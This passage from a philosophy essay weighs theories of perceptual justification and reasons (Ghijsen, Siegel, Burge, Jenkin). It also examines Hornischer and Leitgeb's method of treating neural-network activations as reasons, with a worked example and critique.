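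Ghijsen prefers an externalist foundationalism, on which justification depends partly on facts outside the mind. The chain of support ends at the perceiver's current priors, which are justified if they were acquired reliably. Earlier priors can affect whether the current ones were acquired reliably, but they are not further evidence. Similarly, if you deduced something years ago and have forgotten the premises, they are no longer your evidence for the belief, but its justification still depends on whether the deduction was good.

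Ghijsen also criticises Siegel's idea that experiences start with a positive charge because of how they present the world. If bad inferences can lower an experience's charge, it is unclear why good inferences couldn't supply it. And if facts hidden from the perceiver can affect the charge, it seems strange that the initial charge should come entirely from what the experience is like. The criticism is fair, and it applies equally to other theories on which conscious character alone provides justification.

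The two views differ most clearly when learning goes well but the evidence is bad. Ghijsen imagines news coverage that links a social group with violent crime about 45% of the time, although the group's members commit only 5% of such crimes. A viewer's visual system learns this association, and members of the group start to look dangerous. Ghijsen holds that the resulting beliefs are unjustified because the priors came from a biased sample. Defenders of the first view hold that the victim of a deceiving demon, who receives the same signals as we do and updates on them the same way, has percepts as justified as ours. By the same reasoning, the viewer's percepts could be justified relative to the evidence, though they would lack the stronger kind of justification because better evidence would change the priors.

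Ghijsen's verdict seems better for deciding whether to trust the viewer, though the other verdict may be better for deciding whether the viewer reasoned badly. A network's lasting assumptions would be in its weights, so on Ghijsen's view training helps justify the network's states. Goldman's restriction to processes inside the organism seemed to rule this out.

### Following Bayes's rule and having a reason

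Both views hold that Bayesian processing provides support or passes it on. But a state can agree with Bayes's rule without being based on reasons, for example if the system looks up every posterior in a huge table.

You can have good evidence for a belief and still not be justified in holding it. For example, you might have excellent evidence that it will rain but believe it only because of your horoscope. Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction* to a book on evidence by Kevin McCain distinguishes two accounts of what else is needed. Doxastic accounts require you to have a belief about how your evidence bears on your belief, while causal accounts require your reasons to produce the belief.

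The doxastic account seems to exclude perception, since the visual system has no beliefs about evidence. But the causal account may include too much. The philosopher Nicholas Shea points out that in ordinary inference we have some appreciation that the conclusion follows from the premises, and aren't simply caused to reach it. Siegel doubts that every inference needs this appreciation, since you may watch a post office clerk and conclude that she is kind without being able to identify what in her behaviour supports this. Siegel still doesn't accept everything that psychologists call inference, and thinks many low-level visual processes would not qualify.

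A contrast from the philosopher Peter Railton could help to draw the line. A rat that has learned a route through a maze by association keeps following it after someone moves the cheese. But rats that escape from a maze can run across the top of it to the cheese, along a path that no reward has reinforced. Railton takes this to show that they use a map, and Siegel agrees that a habit formed by reinforcement is not an inference. Similarly, among the Manhattan taxi networks, only the one trained on random walks still produced many valid routes after frequent detours.

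So a percept more plausibly rests on reasons if separate states carry the assumption and the evidence, and if changing either changes the percept as it should. The assumption about light meets at least part of this condition. In 2004, Adams, Graf and Ernst shifted it by letting people feel shapes while they looked at shaded pictures. A table of answers wouldn't change this systematically unless someone rewrote it. This is a modest sense of "reason", though, and someone who agrees with Shea could still say that the visual system doesn't appreciate anything.

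### Warrant without reasons

Perceptual beliefs may not need reasons. In *Entitlement*, Burge uses "warrant" for the epistemic standing a belief must have to be knowledge. He divides it into justification, which is warrant through reason, and entitlement, which is warrant without reason. If you look at a door and believe it is red, you are normally entitled to the belief. You don't need an argument that your eyes are reliable, or a reply to someone who thinks you might be dreaming. Burge thinks philosophers have often demanded such arguments because they took science as their model of knowledge or wanted to refute sceptics.

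Entitlement still requires the belief to come from a competence that tends, and not by accident, to connect beliefs of that type with what makes them true. Even then, a warranted belief isn't always knowledge. If you know that nine tenths of the balls in a bag are red, you are warranted in believing that the first one drawn will be red, but you may not know it, even if it turns out to be true.

The philosopher Hamid Vahid objected that a good theory must allow for beliefs that come from a properly working perceptual system but lack warrant, and that Burge's theory does not. In *Vahid, Burge, and Perceptual Entitlement*, Altschul, Brueckner and Buford (2014) replied with many examples of such beliefs that Burge's theory can allow for.

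Burge applies warrant, including entitlement, only to beliefs and similar propositional states, and to the steps that lead to them. A percept can be accurate, but it isn't the kind of state that can be warranted. The same seems true of the driving network's encoded distance of 12 metres, so entitlement probably doesn't apply to it, even though entitlement doesn't require the network to give reasons. A language model's mark for truth might be warranted if it amounts to a belief and comes from the right kind of competence.

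Jenkin (2020) argues in *The Epistemic Role of Core Cognition* that there are reasons below conscious thought. Her example is the system that infants and adults use to track objects. It receives simple information, for example that a sphere is moving along an arc. It then applies stored assumptions about objects, such as that they are solid, hold together, move along continuous paths and fall when unsupported, and represents the sphere as an object with these properties. The system works automatically and is unaffected by most of what a person knows, so it produces the same representations in a physicist as in a baby.

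Jenkin argues that any state based on reasons is either justified or unjustified, and that these representations are based on reasons. The natural candidates for the reasons are the information about the sphere and the stored assumptions. Jenkin supports the second claim with experiments and with typical signs that a state is based on reasons. The representations also serve as premises, unlike a retinal image. Infants use them to predict where a hidden object will go, and Jenkin thinks infants of that age have no other concept of an object to reason with.

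She describes a finding that when infants see that something doesn't hold together, they also stop expecting it to move continuously or to push other things when it touches them. This resembles withdrawing a conclusion when a premise turns out to be false. But a much simpler mechanism, a switch that turns the whole set of assumptions on or off, would produce the same result. The case that the system responds to reasons would be stronger if it responded to many kinds of contrary evidence, but its isolation from the rest of what people know limits how far it can do so.

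### A neuron's activations as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply the notion of a reason directly to the neurons of artificial networks. They use a mathematical theory by Leitgeb in which reasons are rather like forces. A reason can support several propositions with different strengths, and reasons can oppose each other and combine by addition.

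The method begins with a set of situations, such as images with labels. We run the network on each image and record one neuron's activation. The list of these activations is the neuron's "reasons vector". Suppose we use four frames from the driving network's camera:

| Frame | Pedestrian? | Activation $x_k$ | $e^{x_k}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 2 | 7.39 |
| 2 | yes | 1 | 2.72 |
| 3 | no | 0 | 1 |
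| 4 | no | 0 | 1 |

We start by giving each frame a probability of ¼, so the probability of a pedestrian is ½. The method then multiplies each frame's probability by $e^{x_k}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new probability of a pedestrian is

$$\frac{7.39 + 2.72}{7.39 + 2.72 + 1 + 1} \approx 0.83$$

A reason's strength is half the natural logarithm of the factor by which it changes the odds. Here the odds have gone from 1 to about 5.05, so the neuron provides a reason for "a pedestrian is ahead" with strength ½ ln 5.05 ≈ 0.81. A neuron with the same activation on every frame would have strength 0, and one more active on the empty frames would have negative strength.

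Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using 1,024 test images. Strengths were fairly low in early layers and higher in later ones. They then took images of each digit, found the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit, and shifted their activations in the opposite direction. For every digit except 1, the network's answer changed every time. Getting the network to classify an image as a particular wrong digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

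They also looked for neurons in a small language model whose activations were evidence that a film review was positive or negative. Changing the activations of a few of these neurons in the last layer reversed about 98% of the model's correct answers on new reviews. This shows that the neurons affect the answer, but such an effect isn't very surprising so close to the output. The changes were also large. For example, the rule for the first digit experiment would change a neuron's activation from −2 to 7 if its average activation were 1. It would help to compare these results with those of equally large changes to randomly chosen neurons.

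In another experiment, they trained a digit network to increase how strongly each output neuron supported its own digit. When they added noise designed to fool the networks, this network got 79% of images right, compared with 70% for an ordinary network. With more noise, it got 45% right, compared with 27%. These gains may not show that the network had better reasons, because a different way of training for reasons made the interventions work even better but did not make the network more robust.

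The vocabulary fits the weighted sums that units compute, since in Leitgeb's theory we also scale and add reasons. But the strength assigned to a neuron seems to describe its pattern of activity across all the frames, not its contribution on any one of them. On frame 3, the neuron in the table has an activation of 0, yet its strength for "a pedestrian is ahead" is 0.81. The starting probabilities are also the researchers' own, and the method doesn't require the network to hold them.

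The strength doesn't depend on whether the network uses the neuron either. If we cut all the neuron's outgoing connections, its activations and its strength stay the same. We could also double its activations and halve its outgoing weights, as in the earlier example with distances between activation patterns. The network's output would stay the same, but the strength would rise from 0.81 to about 1.72. And if frames 1 and 2 were the only ones taken at night, the neuron would support "it is night" exactly as strongly as "a pedestrian is ahead".

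So the reasons vector describes a statistical relation in the vocabulary of reasons. The interventions also show that some of the neurons cause the output, as causal accounts of basing require. But the interventions don't show that the network responds to these neurons' activations because of what the activations support.

We could test for that by looking at how the network handles evidence that undermines a reason. Suppose a neuron that responds to human figures raises the driving network's output to 0.8 when it sees the painted sign. The engineers could move the camera back until the edge of the sign comes into view. For comparison, they could show the network a real pedestrian standing in a doorway, which also frames a human figure. If the output falls for the sign but stays high for the pedestrian, the network is either treating the edge of the sign as a reason to discount the figure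 or using a special rule it has learned about signs. The engineers could then try reflections in shop windows, posters on buses and other cases missing from the training images. The more of these the network handled correctly, the less plausible it would be that it had a separate rule for each.
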